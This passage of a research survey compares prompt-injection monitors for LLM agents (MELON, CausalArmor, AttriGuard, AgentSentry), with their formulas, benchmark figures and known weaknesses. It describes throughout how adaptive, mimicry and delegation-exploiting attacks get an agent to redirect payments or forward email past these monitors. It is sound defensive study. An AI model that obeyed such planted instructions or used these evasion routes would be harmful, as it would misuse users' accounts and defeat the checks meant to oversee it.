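*ROPE* includes a separate set of MELON reruns with much lower attack success. An adaptive attacker who did not know the defence succeeded in 2.3% of AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o-mini as the agent and 6.2% with the larger Qwen3-235B. These tests left out the Workspace tasks. A fixed set of attacks that spread their goal over several steps succeeded in up to 71.0% of cases with no defence, but in no more than 0.4% with MELON.

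These low rates came with a large loss of useful work. Under the adaptive attack, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed only 29.5% of user tasks. The loss was worse on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. With no attack, the GPT-4o agent completed 32 of 60 tasks without a defence and 7 with MELON. MELON's premise about harmless runs is weakest when the user's request leaves a value or the action itself to outside content, as it does in 38 of those 60 tasks. A monitor that stops most of the work will also stop most of the attacks, so the low attack success rates on AgentDyn (between 1.3% and 2.8%) are weak evidence that MELON is a good defence.

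*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The most successful attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average when attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they were adaptive. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely beat, including MELON. Part of the increase may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 that the team had selected as vulnerable.

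### How much should the attacker know?

The large gap between these results has led to a dispute about which attacker to test against. He and colleagues used the attacker behind the 82% result as a stress test, and describe it as unlikely in practice. It knew the agent, the defence and the user's exact request, and could see the agent's inputs and outputs, including the monitor's decisions. Their "realistic" attacker has none of this knowledge or access, and has to write attacks that work across many agents and tasks.

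Ma and colleagues take a middle position. Their attacker knows the general types of defence, but not which one is in use or what the user asked for. The attacker can still plant text repeatedly and count the successes, for example by checking whether payments arrive. They consider tests that give the attacker full knowledge useful as a worst case, but object that these often depend on human help, which makes them hard to repeat.

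Even *AutoDojo*'s more limited attacker, with six rounds of revision, raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. *ROPE*, which shares several authors with *AutoDojo*, used the same attacker to test MELON.

Others hold that a defence should work even if attackers know its design. He, Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every technical detail except secret credentials. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a standard test for systems that check an agent's actions from outside the model, in which the attacker knows the policy they enforce. Cryptographers have long assumed that an opponent knows everything about a system except the key, and Wagner and Soto made a similar assumption about intrusion detectors in 2002.

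An "all-knowing" attacker has several advantages, some more realistic than others. Attackers can most easily learn the design, because MELON's paper and code are public. Learning the user's exact request is harder, though many requests to an email or banking agent are predictable.

How much feedback attackers get, and how many attempts they can make, depends on where they practise. On a live system, failed attempts may raise alarms, and an operator who reads them could respond long before the two-hundredth attempt. An attacker who can build a similar agent and run the published monitor can practise in private.

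Practising an attack in private is useful only if the attack still works on the real target. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, they worked again in 67.2% of trials against the same model, but in only 11.8% against a different one. Those trials involved no monitor, but they suggest that an attacker would gain much from knowing which model the agent uses.

Keeping a defence's design secret seems to matter less than how much effort the attacker makes. Nasr and colleagues' attacker had a 76% success rate against MELON without knowing about the defence, and 95% when it knew. The attacker in *ROPE* also did not know about the defence it faced, and its success rate was only 2.3% to 6.2%. It had six rounds to revise its texts, which had to work for many different requests. The two tests also differ in other ways, so this is not a clean comparison.

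All the adaptive tests of MELON used models from 2025 or earlier, so these figures can't be taken as forecasts for current agents, but they can help operators decide what to plan for. If attackers get only a few blind attempts, MELON may stop most of them, though the agent will get less useful work done. If an agent controls something valuable enough for an attacker to spend weeks practising in private, its operator should assume that a determined attacker will get past MELON.

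## Monitors that weaken outside content, early 2026

MELON removes the user's request and checks whether the agent still makes the same tool call. It therefore stops an agent from paying a genuine bill, because the bill alone is enough to prompt the payment. Three monitors from February and March 2026 keep the request and weaken the outside content instead. They check whether the agent would still take an action if outside content could inform it but not direct it.

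In the transfer to Alice, her contact record gives the agent information (an account number), while the planted text gives it an instruction (to pay Mallory). The bill contains some of each. But the user has already told the agent to pay the bill, so the payment should go ahead even if the agent treats the bill only as information.

Outside content can carry information and instructions in the same text, and no existing method separates them cleanly. CausalArmor removes whole tool results to measure their influence, AttriGuard rewrites them in a flatter style, and AgentSentry cuts out the passages that look like commands. All three let the agent continue after an alarm, whereas MELON ends the run.

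### CausalArmor and the influence of each text

Many earlier defences cleaned or checked every tool result, which slowed down harmless runs and sometimes deleted information the agent needed. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) is designed to clean a result only when there is evidence that it is driving a risky action. Its monitor does nothing until the agent proposes a "privileged" action, such as sending a message or writing a file.

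It then runs a leave-one-out test. Let Y be the proposed action and C everything the agent has read so far. The influence of any part X of that context is the amount by which removing X lowers the log probability of Y:

Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

CausalArmor calculates this for the user's request U and for each tool result S. It divides each score by the length of the action in tokens, so that long tool calls don't score higher just for being long. Writing the adjusted scores with a bar, it flags a tool result when

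Δ̄_S > Δ̄_U − τ

The margin τ sets how strict the monitor is. At the default of zero, the monitor flags any tool result with more influence than the user's request. Raising τ makes it flag more results, and at a high enough value it flags all of them.

The next table applies the default rule to the transfer, with made-up probabilities and natural logarithms. It omits the length adjustment because the adjustment can't change which score is larger.

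| Proposed action | Source of the account number | P with everything | P without the request | P without the record | Influence of request | Influence of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Alice | User's request | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 4.6 | 0.05 |
| Pay Alice | Contact record | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Pay Mallory | Planted text in the record | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.000001 | 0.06 | 13.7 |

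CausalArmor would flag the record in the second and third rows, although only the third is an attack. In the second row, the record has a high score because the agent could only guess the account number without it. Removing a text removes both its facts and any commands it contains, so the score combines the influence of both.

On AgentDojo, Kim and colleagues found that the request had the most influence in harmless runs. In hijacked runs, its influence fell sharply while that of one tool result rose sharply. These are aggregate results, so they don't rule out harmless calls like the one in the second row. In *Standing, Not Truth* (2026), Ahad and colleagues later audited such scores on 24 matched cases and reported that changing only the source of a required value moved the score towards the attack range every time.

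### What CausalArmor does after a flag

CausalArmor responds to a flag by cleaning the flagged tool result instead of blocking the action. A second language model does the cleaning, using the user's request and the name of the proposed tool to decide which facts to keep. CausalArmor then blanks out the reasoning the agent has written since that result arrived, and the agent chooses its action again.

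If the cleaner leaves Alice's account number in place, her payment still goes through. A false alarm always causes some delay, but it makes the task fail only when the cleaner removes something the agent needed.

Blanking out the agent's reasoning matters because the agent may already have accepted a planted instruction and planned around it. In one banking example, the agent made the attacker's payment even after the instruction was gone, because its reasoning still included a plan to make it. Without the blanking, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

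Most commercial models don't provide the probabilities that the formula needs, so Kim and colleagues had a smaller open model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, score the agent's proposed actions. It can score all the shortened contexts in one batch, which keeps the delay small. Using a substitute works only if it responds to outside text much as the agent does. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, scoring models with more than 12 billion parameters caught nearly all attacks, while the smallest ones missed more.

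### CausalArmor's results

Kim and colleagues tested three agents on AgentDojo, using its standard "important message" attack phrasing and two new ones that a language model wrote after being shown that the standard one had failed. The attack figures below are averages over the three phrasings, and the last column compares running times on harmless tasks.

| Agent's model | Defence | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Relative time |
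|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 17.2% | 53.6% | 43.8% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MELON | 0.6% | 49.5% | 24.5% | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CausalArmor | 0.5% | 56.3% | 52.7% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 8.2% | 89.4% | 83.8% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | MELON | 0.1% | 74.3% | 41.9% | 2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | CausalArmor | 0.2% | 82.5% | 83.5% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 6.5% | 92.8% | 90.0% | 1.00 |
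| Gemini 3 Pro | CausalArmor | 0.1% | 86.6% | 87.7% | 1.22 |

CausalArmor and MELON stopped about the same share of attacks, but agents with CausalArmor finished roughly twice as many user tasks while under attack. Most of that gain probably comes from the agents continuing to work after an alarm. On harmless tasks, the two stronger agents still lost six or seven points of utility.

The paper reports 629 attack cases, but a rate of 0.11% appears several times in its results, and even one success in 629 would give a higher rate. The 0.11% fits one success in 949, the size of the larger AgentDojo set.

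A second test used *DoomArena*, in which the agent handles customer service for a shop. An attacking language model monitored the conversation and rewrote the product catalogue in response. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor cut attack success from 88.9% to 3.7%, while benign utility fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%. The trained text classifier PIGuard stopped nearly as many attacks but reduced benign utility to 55.1%. Kim and colleagues do not describe the attacker as having information about the monitor's design, so this test is weaker than the adaptive tests used on MELON.

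### A bound that leaves out missed attacks

Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose a run has T steps and m privileged actions would serve the attacker. Let β be the smallest gap in log probability by which the agent prefers the right action to a harmful one when the cleaned text is absent. Let γ be the extra preference for the right action when the cleaned text is present. Then

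P(attack succeeds) ≤ T · m · exp(−(β + γ))

With ten steps, five harmful actions and β + γ = 10, the limit on the probability is 0.23%. With β + γ = 3, the limit is about 250%, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

The proof assumes that γ is positive at every step. If the monitor flags nothing at some step, no text is cleaned, so the probabilities don't change and γ is zero. The bound therefore describes how well cleaning works after the monitor detects an attack, and doesn't cover mimicry attacks, which the monitor fails to detect. Kim and colleagues call the guarantee conditional and recommend using CausalArmor as one layer of defence among several.

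### AttriGuard and control effect

He and colleagues tried to separate commands from facts, which a leave-one-out test cannot do. Let c be a proposed tool call and p(c) its probability when the agent reads the real outside content. Let p⁰(c) be its probability when the agent reads an ideal version of the same content, with all the relevant facts but no power to steer. They define the control effect of the outside content on the call as

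CE(c) = log p(c) − log p⁰(c)

The formula has the same form as CausalArmor's, but it uses weakened text instead of missing text for the comparison. The ideal version of Alice's record still contains her account number, so the probability of paying her might fall only from 0.95 to 0.93, a control effect of 0.02. The probability of paying Mallory might fall from 0.90 to 0.02, a control effect of 3.8. This difference makes it easy to distinguish the attack from the honest payment, which CausalArmor would flag.

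The ideal version is hard to produce. A designer can't just remove whatever made a particular call likely, because identifying that would require already knowing the call's control effect. He and colleagues therefore weaken all outside content in the same general way, whatever the agent has proposed. They also can't measure the probabilities on a commercial model, so AttriGuard instead observes whether the call reappears when the agent reads the weakened text.

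### The second run

The agent reads the real tool results and proposes tool calls. AttriGuard holds these calls back while a helper model rewrites the latest results. The agent's model then runs again with the user's request, the rewritten results and the actions the agent has taken so far.

If a proposed call passes the comparison, it goes ahead with its original arguments. If it fails the comparison, the agent receives an empty result and a warning to stick to the user's task, and the run continues.

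He and colleagues designed AttriGuard to start each step of the second run from the same history of actions as the first, because two runs of the same agent can differ for harmless reasons. One might check a calendar before looking up Alice, and the other might do so afterwards. If the runs had separate histories, such differences would accumulate and the monitor would wrongly flag them as signs of an attack. MELON instead handles differences in timing by storing every call from its masked re-run.

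The helper model can rewrite outside content at three levels, each of which includes the changes made at the level before:

- Level 1 turns structured data into ordinary sentences, because agents tend to treat code-like formats as a cue to call a tool.
- Level 2 turns text that addresses the reader into a neutral description of what the text contains.
- Level 3 removes claims that one action is needed before another can happen.

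The comparison then has up to three steps:

1. If the second run made no call to the same tool, the proposed call fails.
2. If it called the same tool with the same arguments, ignoring formatting, the proposed call passes.
3. If it called the same tool with different arguments, another language model decides. It receives the user's request, the proposed call and the second run's versions, and judges whether the proposed call still fits the request.

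The third step is meant to allow harmless variation, such as two differently worded summaries of the same email. It also makes the monitor depend on a model's judgement when only the arguments differ, including when a payment's recipient has changed from Alice to Mallory.

AttriGuard would probably let the agent pay the bill whether it is genuine or altered, because the user asked for the payment and AttriGuard's rewritten version of the bill still contains an amount and an account number. MELON would stop both payments, so AttriGuard is better for a user with a genuine bill and worse for one with an altered bill.

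### Static results and ablations

In static tests on 882 AgentDojo cases with four attack phrasings, no attack succeeded against AttriGuard with either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama-3.3-70B as the agent. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 16.89% with Gemini and 15.48% with Llama. Benign utility fell from 59.78% to 54.35% with Llama and rose from 57.61% to 67.39% with Gemini. The paper doesn't explain the rise, but AttriGuard also tells the agent to make all its independent calls in a single step, which may have helped Gemini complete the tasks.

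He and colleagues then changed one part of the design at a time, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent and an attack phrasing that names the available tools. The counts below assume a test of 34 user tasks and 230 attack cases, which fits the published percentages.

| Version | Attack success rate | Successful attacks | Benign utility | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, level 2 | 0% | 0 | 70.59% | 24 |
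| Level 1 | 12.17% | 28 | 76.47% | 26 |
| Level 3 | 0% | 0 | 67.65% | 23 |
| Exact matches only, no judge | 0% | 0 | 64.71% | 22 |
| No instruction to group calls | 0.43% | 1 | 67.65% | 23 |
| Agent acts on the rewritten content | 0% | 0 | 61.76% | 21 |

The level of rewriting affected security most. Flattening the format alone let 28 attacks through, and rewriting text that addressed the reader stopped all of them. This supports the idea that those attacks depended on being read as instructions, at least for this one phrasing. The differences in benign utility are much less certain, since each task accounts for three percentage points.

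The last row shows results for a simpler design that has no second run and always gives the agent the rewritten content. This design was just as secure, but utility under attack fell from 66.96% to 54.35%. Rewriting can blur details that the agent needs, so it reduces utility less when the agent uses the rewritten text only to check its decisions.

Level 3 gave no measurable benefit here, but He et al. still chose it for their adaptive test, in which attackers succeeded in 6.56% of cases with Gemini.

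### Where AttriGuard costs most

Benign utility on AgentDojo's travel tasks fell by about 20 percentage points when Llama was the agent. Some of these tasks take up to 18 tool calls, and every call has to pass the comparison. If each harmless call passed independently with probability 0.98, all 18 would pass only about 70% of the time. This calculation overstates the damage, because an agent can sometimes recover from a blocked call, but it shows why the monitor affects long tasks most. He and colleagues attribute the drop to Llama making less consistent choices than the commercial models over long runs. They suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it.

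AttriGuard also made agents take about three times as long to run. Average running time rose from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds with Llama.

Static attacks against AttriGuard had a 0% success rate on AgentDojo, but the paper's abstract wrongly gives that figure for *Agent Security Bench* as well. Average attack success on that benchmark was between 17.0% and 51.6%, depending on the agent. With GPT-4.1-mini, AttriGuard reduced it from 87.9% to 40.4%.

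He and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to the benchmark, which counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack. In some cases the user's own request asks for those tools, so a monitor that trusts the user will allow them. This explanation is plausible, but they do not report how many of the remaining successes it covers.

### What AttriGuard leaves out

He and colleagues exclude two kinds of attack from AttriGuard's scope. The first does harm only through the agent's text, such as a biased review, and is excluded because the monitor checks only tool calls. The second exploits full delegation, in which the user lets outside content decide an action or a crucial argument, as when the user tells the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit.

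AttriGuard still covers partial delegation, where the user lets outside content determine part of what the agent does. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it is not. The page's language can legitimately determine which of the two gets the email. The user never let the page add other recipients, so AttriGuard should catch a message to Carol. But it isn't meant to judge whether the choice between Alice and Bob is correct.

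These exclusions follow from the premise. Control effect measures how much steering the outside content added. The more the user delegates, the less steering an attacker has to add. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot verify whether delegated content is genuine.

### AgentSentry's four replays

AgentSentry, which is unrelated to the similarly named Agent-Sentry, varies both the user's request and the outside content. Zhang, Xu and colleagues first described it in *AgentSentry* in February 2026, and later revised the design and repeated the tests. This account follows the revised version.

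Each time a tool returns a result, AgentSentry pauses before the agent's next action, replays up to four versions of the situation and compares them. The replays can propose tool calls but never execute them. Two of them replace the user's request with a fixed question. Like MELON's neutral request, the question brings out any commands in the content, but it asks openly whether the content is an attempt to control the agent. The model has to quote the passages responsible and name the action they call for. AgentSentry then produces the cleaned content by deleting only those passages.

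If the agent is about to obey the instruction to pay Mallory, the four replays should come out like this:

| | Original content | Cleaned content |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Pay Mallory | Pay Alice |
| Fixed question | Pay Mallory | No call |

Zhang and colleagues compare the cells in pairs. Let a be the action the agent is about to take and m the action that the fixed question brings out. Write p for how often an action appears in a given replay. The four contrasts are:

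| Contrast | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| p(a, request, original) − p(a, question, original) | Whether the agent's action depends on the user's request |
| p(m, question, original) − p(m, question, cleaned) | Whether the deleted passages were the source of the suspected command |
| p(a, request, cleaned) − p(a, question, cleaned) | Whether the action depends on the request once the command has gone |
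| p(a, request, original) − p(a, request, cleaned) | Whether the agent's action depends on the deleted passages |

The first contrast resembles MELON's test, and the last resembles AttriGuard's. Each replay ran once in the experiments, so p was always 0 or 1. The main alarm rule requires the second and fourth contrasts to be positive. In the example both equal 1, because the payment to Mallory disappears when the planted passage is removed.

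If the agent had ignored the instruction and proposed to pay Alice, the fourth contrast would be 0, because that payment remains after the cleaning. The main rule would allow the payment. If the model finds no commands in the content, there is nothing to delete and the monitor raises no alarm.

Zhang and colleagues traced a run in which the user wanted to schedule a lunch and a calendar entry contained an instruction to forward the user's email. The fixed question exposed the instruction from the start. In the first two steps, though, the agent looked up a contact and created the event, and it still proposed both actions when it read the cleaned calendar. At the third step it proposed to read the unread email, but it did not propose this when it read the cleaned calendar. AgentSentry therefore raised an alarm, and the agent finished scheduling the lunch.

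Two further rules cover attacks that take effect slowly. One raises an alarm if the agent's action matches a suspected command from any of the last three steps. The other checks for a trend over three steps in which the user's request loses influence or the outside content gains it.

With the published settings, the trend rule is broader than described. Steps without a suspected command count as zero, so from the third step onwards the first command that AgentSentry finds triggers the rule, whether or not the agent was about to obey. Zhu and colleagues rejected that kind of alarm for MELON because it would interrupt too many users. It does less harm here because AgentSentry responds by cleaning the content.

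### Repair instead of a stop

After an alarm, the agent chooses an action again using the cleaned content and the unchanged user request. AgentSentry allows the new action only if the operator's policy permits the tool and each sensitive argument comes from the request, trusted records or the cleaned content. If the agent can't find such an action, it replies without taking one.

An ablation on 560 Workspace cases, with Qwen3-Max as the agent, measured the effect of this repair. The full system let no attacks through and completed 517 user tasks under attack. A version that stopped the run at each alarm also let no attacks through but completed only 310 tasks. Detection was identical in the two versions, so the repair accounts for all 207 extra tasks.

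The system depends heavily on its fixed question. In the same ablation, when Zhang and colleagues replaced the question with a simple paraphrase of the user's request, attack success rose to 21.07%, close to the 22.50% recorded with no cleaning at all. AgentSentry's alarm depends on behaviour, but it can delete only what the model finds and quotes, so it still relies on recognising commands in text, as the text detectors do.

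### A side-by-side test

The revised AgentSentry paper also tests all four monitors on the same cases, with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max as agents. The paper reports averages over three attack types, but its percentages are consistent with each AgentDojo workplace having received only one type. The next table therefore pools the counts implied by those percentages, for a total of 2,847 attack runs and 291 harmless runs across the three agents.

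| Defence | Successful attacks | Utility under attack | Harmless runs with an intervention | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 918 (32.2%) | 46.3% | 0 | 78.7% |
| MELON | 19 (0.7%) | 29.5% | 51 (17.5%) | 66.3% |
| CausalArmor | 296 (10.4%) | 46.9% | 164 (56.4%) | 69.4% |
| AttriGuard | 101 (3.5%) | 72.9% | 68 (23.4%) | 73.5% |
| AgentSentry | 0 | 77.8% | 11 (3.8%) | 77.3% |

AgentSentry scored best on every measure, but its own designers ran the comparison. None of the 949 attacks on each agent succeeded, though the designers calculate that the true success rate could still be as high as 0.39%. That limit applies only to the kinds of attack they tested.

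CausalArmor did far worse here than in its own paper. It intervened in more than half of the harmless runs, as one would expect if it often mistakes useful facts for content that is controlling the agent. It also did worse against attacks, which is harder to explain. A poor match between its scoring model and the agents may be part of the reason, because the agents were different from those in the original paper, and Kim and colleagues had found that the scoring model worked best with an agent from a related model family.

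Some of AttriGuard's 101 misses probably belong to the categories that He and colleagues exclude. At least one travel attack in the set only requires the agent to praise a hotel in its answer, so there is no harmful tool call to check. All 19 of MELON's misses were also in Travel. In a traced example, AgentSentry's trend rule flagged the hotel attack before the agent wrote its answer.

Most AgentDojo attacks take effect soon after the agent reads them. Zhang and colleagues therefore built 96 longer workflows, in which the planted content might pass through the agent's memory or combine with other material before doing harm. Eleven attacks succeeded against AgentSentry, 37 against CausalArmor and 71 against AttriGuard. MELON let 32 through, but only by withholding the emails users had asked for, so it completed none of their tasks.

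They also tried attacks aimed at particular parts of AgentSentry's design. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two also worked against AgentSentry. In both, the outside content made a false claim but gave no command, so AgentSentry found nothing to delete. It tests whether an action depends on commands and cannot check whether a claim is true. The 19 attacks were variations on a few originals, written in advance, so the result is weaker evidence than a test against an attacker who can keep revising.

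AgentSentry roughly doubled running time, from 26.4 to 50.1 seconds under attack and from 17.1 to 38.0 seconds on harmless tasks. In a separate trial on OpenClaw, a platform for agents that run on a user's own machine, it raised an alarm in 113 of 120 attacked workflows and in 2 of 60 harmless ones.

### The four comparisons

All four monitors compare the agent's real situation with an altered one, but they alter different things and rely on different premises.

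| Monitor | What changes | What stays fixed | What raises the alarm | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | A neutral request replaces the user's, and the record of past actions is dropped | Tool results | The agent's call matches one from the masked re-run | A hijacked action hardly depends on the user's request, and a harmless one does |
| CausalArmor | The request or one tool result is missing | The proposed action and the rest of the context | Removing a tool result lowers the action's probability more than removing the request does | One piece of outside text has more influence than the user on a hijacked action, but not on a harmless one |
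| AttriGuard | Outside content is rewritten to weaken its commands | The user's request and past actions | The proposed call fails to reappear in an acceptable form | Harmless calls need only facts from outside content, and hijacked calls need its commands |
| AgentSentry | A fixed question replaces the request, suspected commands are deleted, or both | Past actions, the available tools and the rest of the content | Mainly, the agent's action and the suspected command both disappear after the deletion | The model can find planted commands, and deleting them leaves the facts the task needs |

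## Influence and authorisation, mid to late 2026

MELON, CausalArmor, AttriGuard and AgentSentry are all designed to identify what led an agent to propose an action. In August 2026, Ahad and colleagues objected that security depends instead on whether the user authorised the action. In most benchmark attacks, checking the cause gives the same result as checking authorisation, because the planted text causes the harmful action and has no authority to order it.

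Influence and authorisation differ in the transfer to Alice. The account number that the agent looked up has to influence the payment, but the banking tool that supplied it has no authority over who gets paid. The payment is as legitimate as it would be if the user had typed the number.

Ordinary tests can't show whether a monitor responds to influence or to authorisation, because the outside text, the proposed action and the authorisation all change between a harmless run and an attacked one.

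### Changing only the source of a value

Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases to separate influence from authorisation. Each case had two versions with the same user permission, action and intended effect, and only the source of one needed value changed. For example, the user's request contained Alice's account number in one version, and a legitimate tool returned the same number in the other. The group then made the action unauthorised while keeping the same tool, such as by changing the recipient to Mallory. There were six cases each for sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack.

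They scored each action with CausalArmor's leave-one-out measure, expressed as a margin between the influence of the user's request and that of outside text:

margin = Δ̄_U − Δ̄_S

A lower margin looks more like an attack. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, supplied the probabilities.

| Result | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the margin when the value came from a tool | 1.18 | 1.01 |
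| Average further fall when the action became unauthorised | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Cases that moved towards "attack" when only the source changed | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Cases that moved towards "attack" when the action became unauthorised | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Cases in which the source change had the larger effect | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

With Llama, the whole shift came from a fall of 0.43 in the request's influence and a rise of 0.75 in the tool result's, as the measure's formula implies. Unauthorised actions still scored as more suspicious on average, so the score contains evidence of attacks, but a harmless change moved it about twice as far as the change that mattered. The evidence from individual cases is much stronger for Llama than for Gemma, where the harmless change had the larger effect in only 14 cases.

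The cases were constructed, and the group gave the unauthorised actions to the scoring models instead of waiting for an agent to choose them, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the problem arises in use. Ahad and colleagues also examined 29 sensitive decisions in harmless AgentDojo tasks. The request had the most influence in 75.0% of decisions where the user had supplied the needed value, but in only 16.7% of those where a tool had to supply it. This difference is in the expected direction, but the two groups contained only eight and eleven decisions.

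This part of CausalArmor had no released code, so the group reconstructed it from the published description. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, their version let through 3.4% of attacks, compared with 0.5% in the original paper, so it may differ from the real system in important ways. The reconstruction also intervened in 18 of 26 harmless decisions, which is consistent with the AgentSentry comparison, where CausalArmor intervened in more than half of harmless runs.

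### From a score to a decision

Moving the threshold did not fix the problem. With the threshold at zero, changing the source alone turned "allow" into "flag" in 20 of the 24 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma. When Ahad and colleagues set the threshold low enough to flag no authorised action, the monitor caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

AttriGuard should perform better, because its second run keeps the facts and weakens only the commands. For each case, the group ran it ten times on the authorised action and ten times on the unauthorised one, with outside text that conflicted with the user's instruction.

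| Outcome | Authorised actions (240) | Unauthorised actions (240) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically, because the second run made the same call | 70 | 138 |
| Went to the judging model | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judging model | 112 (66.3% of those judged) | 86 (85.1% of those judged) |
| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

The judging model was rightly stricter with unauthorised actions, but more than half of them never reached it. This may be because the rewriting preserved the changed recipient as a fact, though Ahad and colleagues did not establish the cause.

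Overall, AttriGuard blocked authorised actions more often than unauthorised ones. The difference may be zero, since the 95% interval runs from a block rate 36.3 percentage points lower for unauthorised actions to one 14.6 points higher. The test had too few independent cases (24) to settle whether AttriGuard can tell the two apart, but it gave no sign that it did.

### Live runs with conflicting text

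AttriGuard did better in the same group's live test. They chose 14 ordinary tasks in advance and ran each with no added text, with text that agreed with the user, and with text that conflicted with the user. They ran each combination five times with AttriGuard and five times without it, a total of 420 runs.

| Added text | AttriGuard | Unauthorised outcome | User's authorised outcome achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
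| None | Off | 0 of 70 | 41 of 70 |
| None | On | 0 of 70 | 35 of 70 |
| Agrees with the user | Off | 0 of 70 | 60 of 70 |
| Agrees with the user | On | 0 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Conflicts with the user | Off | 17 of 70 (24.3%) | 38 of 70 (54.3%) |
| Conflicts with the user | On | 2 of 70 (2.9%) | 47 of 70 (67.1%) |

AttriGuard cut unauthorised outcomes by 21.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.3 to 42.9). The group had predicted that it would reduce authorised outcomes more when the text conflicted than when it agreed, but the difference was in the opposite direction. Authorised outcomes appeared to rise under conflict, though this could be chance, since the interval runs from a loss of 11.4 points to a gain of 38.6.

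The agent's behaviour after a block explains part of the contrast with the earlier test. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals under conflict, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked nine legitimate proposals, and the agent did not recover in any of those runs. A count of blocked actions therefore misses much of what matters to the user. A benchmark's own task check can miss it too, as 13 of the 420 runs passed the check even though the authorised effect was missing.

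The live test used only 14 tasks and one fixed conflicting instruction, so it doesn't show how AttriGuard would fare against an attacker who adapts. Ahad and colleagues also found that a fault in the version they ran let 18 of 168 sensitive calls go ahead unchecked after an earlier intervention. They disclosed the fault, and a local patch restored the check.

### When the user delegates the action

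In the transfer to Alice, the user leaves a value open but names the recipient, so a monitor can check the payment against that name. The monitor has no such name to check when the user delegates the choice of action. Suppose a user asks an agent to do everything on a shared to-do list that includes a payment to a plumber. Someone who can edit the list adds a payment to Mallory, in the same form as the other items.

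Both payments depend on the list, not on the details of the request. MELON's masked re-run would probably produce both payments, and CausalArmor would probably rank the list as the strongest influence on each. AttriGuard's rewriting would treat the two items alike, so either both payments would tend to remain after rewriting or neither would.

More generally, let D be any measure of dependence. If honest and hijacked actions have the same distribution of D, then for every threshold t

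P(D > t | hijacked) = P(D > t | honest)

The monitor then flags attacks and honest work at exactly the same rate. If it catches 99% of attacks on such tasks, it also stops 99% of the legitimate actions. Real attacks often resemble the user's own list items less closely, and a monitor may still catch those, but an attacker does not have to leave a difference in D. In Wagner and Soto's terms, a monitor that accepts every honest delegation of this kind has harmful traces in A.

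The plumber's case differs from Mallory's in who wrote the item and whether the user meant to trust that person, and the dependence score includes neither fact. A monitor that checks authorisation directly has the same gap when the authorisation is too broad. *APEX* describes a defence that turns the user's request into a set of permitted effects before the agent reads any outside content. It excludes attacks that the request itself permits, such as when the user asks for a reply based on an email thread and the attacker controls only the reply's content. Those cases need a separate safety policy for the task.

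Ma and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time overall and 54.2% of the time on tasks where outside content decided the action. The 54.2% figure probably rests on few cases, since the published percentages for that group are consistent with a total of 24. PIGuard reads text instead of comparing behaviour, so the result supports the broader point that delegation helps attackers, but not the specific argument about D.

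The usual fallback is to ask the user to approve the action. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, this lets attackers target the user's judgement and causes approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. The paper describes the deepest open problem in the area as the lack of a principled account of which such tasks can be made secure.

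### How many alarms would be real

Fatigue depends on how many alarms turn out to be real. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked this out for host intrusion detection using Bayes' theorem. If π is the share of runs that are hijacked, d the share of hijacked runs the monitor catches and f its false positive rate, then

P(hijacked | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

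If 1,000 of a million runs are hijacked, a monitor that catches 99% of attacks and has MELON's false positive rate of 9.28% on AgentDojo would catch 990 of them. It would also flag 92,707 of the 999,000 harmless runs, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. The detection rate has little effect on that share, which would fall only from 1.06% to 0.75% if the monitor caught 70% of attacks.

The next table keeps detection at 99% and varies the other two numbers. The 3.78% row uses AgentSentry's intervention rate from its designers' own comparison.

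| False positive rate | Real alarms if 1 run in 100 is hijacked | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.28% | 9.7% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 3.78% | 20.9% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 50.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 90.9% | 49.8% | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.8% | 49.8% |

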